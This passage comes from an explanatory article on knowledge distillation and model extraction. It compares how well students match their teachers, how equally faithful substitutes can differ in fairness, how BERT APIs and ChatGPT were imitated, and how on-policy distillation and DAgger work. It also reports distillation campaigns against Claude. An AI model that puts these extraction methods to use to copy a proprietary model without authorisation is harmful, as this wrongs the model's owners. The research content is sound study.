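| TinyImageNet | 84.7% | 81.0% | 84.9% | 60.5% | 60.7% | 60.5% |
| TinyImageNet, augmented teacher | 80.4% | 80.5% | 86.4% | 64.0% | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| Spoken commands | 85.6% | 87.5% | 88.6% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 88.4% |
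| ImageNet | 73.6% | 74.1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| Shakespeare, next character | 75.4% | 75.8% | 81.8% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 58.1% |

On house numbers, models trained without the teacher's scores agreed with the teacher as often as the student did, because they had learned the same task from the same labels. The student's 95.8% fidelity therefore doesn't show that it copied the teacher. The uniform control was also more accurate than the student in four of the six rows, so much of the usual benefit of distillation seems to be regularisation. On ImageNet and Shakespeare, however, the teacher's scores improved both agreement and accuracy.

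How much a student can learn about its teacher depends on what the teacher's scores contain beyond the true labels. The ordinary TinyImageNet teacher classified 99.98% of its training images correctly but only 60.5% of test images. Its scores on the training images were almost identical to the true labels, so they revealed little about its errors. Augmenting the teacher's training data lowered its accuracy on the training images to 84%, and its students then agreed with it about 6 points more than the controls did.

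Most of the added agreement was on the teacher's mistakes. This does not contradict Oliynyk and colleagues' finding that substitutes copy mistakes badly, because they measured the total share of mistakes copied, while this study measured the gain over a control. Two independent models already agree on most of the right answers, so there is little agreement left to gain there. Suppose a control repeats 96% of the teacher's right answers and 40% of its mistakes. Distillation can then add at most 4 percentage points on the right answers but up to 60 on the mistakes.

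A consistent mistake can be easy to copy. In one test, the researchers trained a small text model, the teacher, on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha". Given ordinary text up to "th", the teacher completed the word as "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. Independent models wrote "tha" 106 times and "the" 665 times on average. Students with $\alpha=0.9$ wrote "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times, close to the teacher's counts.

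These students learned from the true labels and a full training set as well as from the teacher. An imitator with few queries usually has neither. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* tested distillation with scarce data, using teachers trained on the whole dataset. The table gives the gain in accuracy on CIFAR-100 from distillation and from label smoothing, which mixes the true label with equal scores for the other classes.

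| Share of training images | Accuracy with true labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 0.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 10% | 35.4% | 0.4 points | 25.5 points |
| 40% | 65.7% | 0.6 points | 8.8 points |
| 100% | 74.4% | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |

Generic softening explains almost none of the gain when images are few. The teacher's scores must have contained information useful to the students, but the accuracies don't show whether that information was about the classes in general or about how that particular teacher classifies images.

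Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, offer a third explanation, that distillation speeds up training but does not improve the final model. They prove that for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, distillation reaches a well-performing student asymptotically faster than ordinary training. This is compatible with the difficulties Stanton and colleagues found, because a student can learn to do the task well without learning the teacher's exact function.

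### Would longer training close the gap?

Beyer and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that a student always reaches its teacher eventually, given function matching and far more training than usual. Their students of a 152-layer ResNet seem to bear this out:

| Task | Training images | Longest training | Student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1,020 | 1,000,000 passes | 96.9% | 97.8% |
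| Cat and dog breeds | 3,312 | 30,000 passes | 91.06% | 91.03% |
| Food | about 68,000 | 3,000 passes | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| Scenes | about 76,000 | 3,000 passes | 74.3% | 74.2% |

On three of the four tasks, the student became at least as accurate as the teacher, but these accuracies don't determine how often the two agree. Agreement could be anywhere from 82% to almost 100% for cat and dog breeds, and as low as 48% for scenes. On food, the student is about one point more accurate than the teacher, so they must disagree on at least about 1% of the images. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a retained score should not be the default evidence that distillation succeeded. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance in language models.

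The number of training steps does not explain why the two groups reached different conclusions. The 20-layer student of Stanton and colleagues processed about 250 million images over 5,000 passes and still disagreed with its teacher on a sixth of the training set. The student of Beyer and colleagues processed about 100 million and matched its teacher's accuracy on cat and dog breeds. However, the two studies used different networks and augmentations, and Beyer and colleagues also regard optimisation as the bottleneck.

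An experiment could settle whether long training copies the teacher or mainly teaches the task. It would train students like those of Beyer and colleagues for increasingly long periods and measure their agreement with the teacher, separately for the teacher's right answers and its mistakes. Control students would learn in the same way from a different, equally accurate teacher. If long training copies the teacher, the share of its mistakes that the students repeat should rise towards 100% and move further above the controls' share. If long training mainly teaches the task, the students' share should level off near the controls'. Agreement on newly distorted training images would show whether optimisation was still limiting the match.

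### Equal fidelity, different decisions

The remaining disagreement matters because substitutes with similar fidelity can disagree with the target about different people. Baltz and colleagues studied this in June 2026, using variants of a substitute with some of its units randomly switched off. With $s$ for the original substitute and $R$ for the set of variants, they measured

$$\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in R}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne s(x_i)],\qquad \text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{h\in R}\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne s(x_i)]$$

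Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one variant contradicts the substitute. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single variant contradicts it.

For a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, fidelity stayed close to 96%. No variant disagreed with the substitute on more than 4.4% of the images, but ambiguity ranged from 30% to 74%, depending on how many units were switched off. For a classifier that labels financial news by sentiment, fidelity was at least 92%. Even with at most 3% of units switched off, ambiguity was between 14% and 32%.

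Ambiguity grows with the number of variants, so a high value can be less alarming than it sounds. If each of 5,000 variants contradicted the substitute on a different 0.02% of people, ambiguity would be 100%, although any two variants would agree on almost everyone. One census task, predicting whether people had stayed in the same home, gave similar results, with discrepancy near zero and ambiguity between 40% and 100%. Discrepancy is the better guide to how much the choice of substitute could matter overall.

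Baltz and colleagues also compared how the variants treated Black and white people in the census data. They measured statistical parity, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, and equal opportunity, the same difference among people whose true label is positive. Both measures varied noticeably between variants for the income and employment classifiers, but much less for the one that predicted moving home. Some variants also had lower fidelity, especially for income, which may explain part of the variation.

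Two substitutes with equal fidelity can differ in fairness. Suppose a target approves half of the applicants in each of two groups of 500, and two substitutes each disagree with it on 50 of the 1,000 applicants, giving both a fidelity of 95%. Substitute A's errors are spread evenly over both groups and both kinds of decision, so it still approves 50% of each group. Substitute B rejects 50 people from the second group whom the target approves, so it approves 50% of the first group but only 40% of the second. An auditor who examined substitute B would wrongly conclude that the target is biased against the second group.

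The risk is greater for small groups. If the second group had only 100 of the 1,000 applicants, 50 disagreements could shift its approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

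## The same problem when language models are imitated

Language models process text, unlike the image classifiers in most of the experiments so far. They process it in pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words. Some models only classify text, and copying one of these is much like copying an image classifier. Others generate text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

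### Random words as queries

One experiment seems to contradict the argument that queries must resemble the inputs that matter. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) adapted BERT, a publicly available language model pretrained on a large body of text, to four tasks. They then copied each resulting target with a substitute that also started from BERT's public weights. The imitator had no examples of the tasks. It sent either random words or Wikipedia text, put into the right form by simple rules. For question answering, a query was a paragraph plus a "question" that began with a word such as "what", followed by random words from the paragraph.

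The table gives accuracy on real test inputs and, in brackets, agreement with the target. For the task of finding an answer in a paragraph, the figures are F1 scores, which measure how much the words of two answers overlap.

| Task | Queries | Target | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | 67,349 | 93.1% | 90.1% (92.8%) | 91.4% (94.9%) |
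| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | 85.8% | 76.3% (80.4%) | 77.8% (82.2%) |
| Find the answer in a paragraph | 87,599 | 90.6 | 79.1 (78.1) | 86.1 (86.6) |
| Yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | 76.1% | – | 66.8% (72.5%) |
| Yes-or-no questions | 471,350 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% (84.7%) |

The substitutes did well on reviews and on finding answers, but not on yes-or-no questions. Always giving the more common answer would get 62.1% of those questions right, and substitutes trained on random words failed completely on them. Natural text helped more when there were fewer queries. With about 6,700 queries on the review task, substitutes trained on random words reached 75.9% accuracy, while those trained on Wikipedia sentences reached 89.6%.

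An imitator who tested these substitutes on held-out queries would have greatly underestimated them. The substitute's agreement with the target was 59.2 on new nonsense questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, compared with 86.6 on real questions. To see why, Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering targets that differed only in their random seed. Their agreement with one another was 90.4 on real questions, 53.0 on the Wikipedia nonsense and 41.2 on random words. A target's answers to nonsense therefore depend heavily on its random seed, whose effects are hard to copy and matter little for real questions.

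Nonsense queries on which all five targets tended to agree produced better substitutes than the same number chosen at random. The targets' answers to these queries probably reflect the task more than any particular target, so they should improve a substitute's accuracy more than its ability to reproduce the target's own mistakes.

### What pretraining contributed

Krishna and colleagues also trained QANet, a question-answering network that had not been pretrained on a large body of text. It scored 79.5 when trained on the original training questions with the target's answers, and 58.9 when trained on the nonsense questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. That is a loss of about 21 points, compared with 4.5 for BERT. QANet's size does not explain the larger loss, because it was large enough to learn the task from the original questions.

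Even QANet used pretrained lists of numbers that represent the meanings of single words. Without them, it scored 70.3 with the original questions and 43.2 with random words.

A stronger pretrained substitute also did better than one that matched the target's design. After learning from the BERT target's answers to the Wikipedia nonsense, an XLNet substitute scored 89.2 and a BERT substitute scored 86.1. As with pretrained image substitutes, the weights already held much of what the substitute needed, in this case how words relate to one another.

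Pretraining could not make up for answers that contained almost no information. In another test, the target could reply that a question had no answer, and it gave that reply to 97.2% of the random-word queries. The substitute trained on these replies scored 26.6 on real questions that had answers, while the target scored 82.1.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Copying a model that writes text on any subject is much harder than copying a classifier, because the substitute must match the target on almost anything a user might ask. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this with ChatGPT as the target in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Their substitutes included the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, an openly available language model.

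They compared two sets of training data. The broad set contained tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online, on many subjects. The narrow set contained 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The table gives the scores on that test. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
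|---|---|---|
| None added | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on the narrow set closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and almost two thirds for the larger one. Training on the broad set made both models worse. Some of the difference may come from the form of the answers rather than the knowledge in them. The test checks for an exact short answer, which models learn to give from the narrow set, whereas from the broad set they learn to write like a chatbot.

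The broad conversations did teach the models ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the substitute trained on the most data and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the substitutes' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, although the substitutes had not improved on tests of facts, coding or problem solving. Readers without expert knowledge could easily assume that a model that writes like ChatGPT is also as capable.

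Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger starting model helped much more than additional conversations. They concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either a better starting model or a far larger and more varied set of answers.

### Have reasoning models changed the picture?

Later results show that imitation can pass on difficult skills, at least when the training data covers them thoroughly. Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and a student model can learn from these steps as well as from the answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes training Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on another model's solutions to 400,000 problems. The student then solved 60% of the AIME 2024 problems, which come from a difficult mathematics competition for school students.

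This goes well beyond copying style, so the pessimism of 2023 was too strong for mathematics. The result still fits the finding that imitation improves performance on the tasks the collected answers cover. The student also started from a much more capable base than LLaMA. Its progress slowed as the data grew, much as it did for image substitutes. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that going from 60% to 70% by the same method would take about 2 million problems, which is roughly 4 points for each doubling of the data.

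The student still picks up the style of its training text, including how mistakes are handled. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) trained a model of the same size on 40,000 solutions to chemistry problems. Before training, the model revised an earlier step (backtracked) 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. The training solutions contained only 0.23 backtracks per 1,000 tokens, and after training the student's rate fell to 0.27. The teacher may have had little to correct because it could see the right product when it wrote the solutions, and its instructions also asked it to be concise.

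A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student either. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points to earlier findings that small models can struggle to learn from the solutions of much stronger ones. To measure whether a solution suits a particular student, it shows the student part of a correct solution and counts how often the student finishes it correctly.

### Millions of exchanges

Companies that imitate commercial language models can send far more queries than any of the image experiments that used a few thousand photographs. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three AI companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for unauthorised distillation. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

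Anthropic's later *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) gives a larger figure, attributing over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that new defences had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%.

Each exchange also contains many training examples, because the student learns to predict every token of the answer from the text before it. If an answer averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens, about 100 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. With that much data, the sampling gap should be small on the kinds of task the student was trained on. According to Anthropic, the exchanges it reported in February focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, so the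 shift gap could still be large on other subjects. The counts don't measure how closely any resulting model matches Claude.

### When the student continues its own text

Text generation adds a second mismatch, even if the training questions are exactly the ones users will ask. The student learns to predict each token after text that the teacher wrote, but in use it must continue its own text. If it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, the next input is unlike the training data. Researchers call this exposure bias. It is a shift gap in which the deployment distribution depends on the student.

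Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied the same problem in programs that learn to act by watching an expert, for example to steer a car in a racing game. Suppose the student makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in a situation the expert would have reached. In the worst case, a first mistake at step $t$ makes that step and every later one wrong. Over $L$ steps, the expected number of mistakes is then at most

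$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}\epsilon\,(L-t+1)=\epsilon\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}\le L^2\epsilon$$

If the student instead has an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations it actually reaches, the expected number of mistakes is only $L\epsilon$. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the number of mistakes really does grow with the square of the length, as long as $\epsilon$ is small. The expected number in that example is

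$$\frac{L}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{L+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

This formula fits a series of yes-or-no outputs in which one mistake makes later outputs wrong until a second mistake reverses it. The table compares the two cases for an error rate of 0.1%.

| Steps | Error rate holds only after correct outputs | Error rate holds after the student's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 mistakes | 0.1 mistakes |
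| 200 | 17.7 mistakes | 0.2 mistakes |
| 1,000 | 284 mistakes | 1 mistake |

*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) applies the quadratic argument to distilled reasoning models, treating each token as a step. That argument concerns the number of wrong tokens. For a mathematics problem marked only on the final answer, the relevant quantity is the chance that the student departs from the teacher at all. This chance is at most $L\epsilon$, where $L$ is the number of tokens and $\epsilon$ is the error rate per token, so the bound grows linearly with length. It still gives no guarantee for a solution of 4,000 tokens with an error rate of 0.1%, because $L\epsilon$ is then 4 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

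These are worst cases, and a student that corrects its mistakes can do much better. But it has little chance to learn to correct mistakes from a teacher that rarely makes them. The chemistry student's training solutions, for example, contained almost no backtracking.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The student learns from the expert's demonstrations.
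2. The student then acts by itself, and the program records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert says what it would have done in each of those situations.
4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier ones, retrains the student and returns to the second step.

Ross and colleagues prove that, for a suitable loss and with enough rounds and data, one of the students has an extra cost of at most $uL\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. The term $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single student in the class can achieve on all the situations collected over $N$ rounds. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. It is at most 1 if the cost counts disagreements with the expert. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, even with the expert in control, $u$ can grow with $L$, and the guarantee is no better than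 before. The guarantee is also weak if the student cannot fit the expert's answers in such varied situations, because $\epsilon_N$ is then large.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the teacher then calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens after the same preceding text. Training makes the student less likely to write tokens that it favours more than the teacher does. With $S$ for the student's probabilities, $T$ for the teacher's, $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the token at step $t$, a common loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

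$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim S}\Big[\sum_{t}\log S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss.

This is augmentation with fresh labels. The input is the prompt plus the student's text so far, and the label is the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Suppose the teacher's solution reads "7 × 8 = 56, and 56 + 4 = 60", but the student has written "7 × 8 = 54, and". A copied label would be the teacher's next number, 56, which no longer follows from the text. A fresh label is what the teacher would write after the student's mistake, which might be a correction.

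This method draws inputs from the student's current input distribution in use, whereas gradient steps and random crops alter existing inputs to make new ones. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes the method as changing which prefixes (the text before the next token) receive the teacher's supervision. The imitator still has to choose the prompts, so the method cannot make up for a subject they leave out.

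Thinking Machines Lab applied this method to the student that had reached 60% on AIME 2024. The score rose to 70% after about 77,000 prompts, compared with an estimated 2 million in total for further training on the other model's text. The student wrote four answers per prompt, so the teacher scored roughly 308,000 answers. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that the method used 9 to 30 times less computation, depending on whether the computation needed to produce the original training text is included. The comparison relies on an extrapolation. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain is three more problems solved.

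"Qwen3 Technical Report" describes a similar advantage for on-policy distillation over reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. From a starting score of 55.0% on AIME 2024, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours. The teacher's probabilities give the student information about every token, whereas a reward for the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong.

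### Limits of the teacher's scores

A student that learns only from its own text may never discover some of the teacher's methods. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the reverse divergence hardly penalises a student for omitting something the teacher does. Suppose a teacher solves 90% of problems of a certain type with algebra and 10% with geometry, while the student uses geometry only 0.1% of the time. For the choice of method alone, the reverse divergence is 0.10, while the forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's text instead of the student's, is 0.37. The student would use geometry about once in 1,000 answers, so the teacher would have almost no geometry to score.

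*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. It trained a small student model on solutions to mathematics problems, then tested it on AIME 2024 with 64 attempts per problem. The student's average score was 11.1% after training on its own solutions and 8.7% after training on the teacher's. But it solved more of the problems at least once after training on the teacher's solutions, 46.7% compared with 41.7%. This difference is only one or two problems and is similar to the variation between runs. A method that mixed the two sources did best on both measures, with 11.5% and 50.0%.

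The teacher's fresh labels can also be poor guidance. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) finds that a teacher that solves problems well may still give unreliable guidance on a student's unfinished answers, so it first trains the teacher to continue such answers successfully. This may produce a better student, but that student no longer copies the original teacher.

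*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for successful distillation: the student and teacher must have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that the student did not encounter in training, not just a higher test score.

Most of these results measure how well the student performs, not how closely it matches its teacher. In an early experiment, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) used a teacher that solved 20.5% of a set of school mathematics problems and a student of the same design that solved 14.4%. After distillation the student did better than its teacher, so it cannot have been an exact copy. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) proposes a more direct test of what a student has learned from its teacher. For each part of the student's answer, it compares the teacher's probability with the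 student's probability before training. If the teacher's is much higher, that part probably comes from the teacher.

On-policy distillation is also mainly for people who can run the teacher themselves. It needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, and Gudibande and colleagues note that such probabilities are typically unavailable to someone imitating a commercial model.
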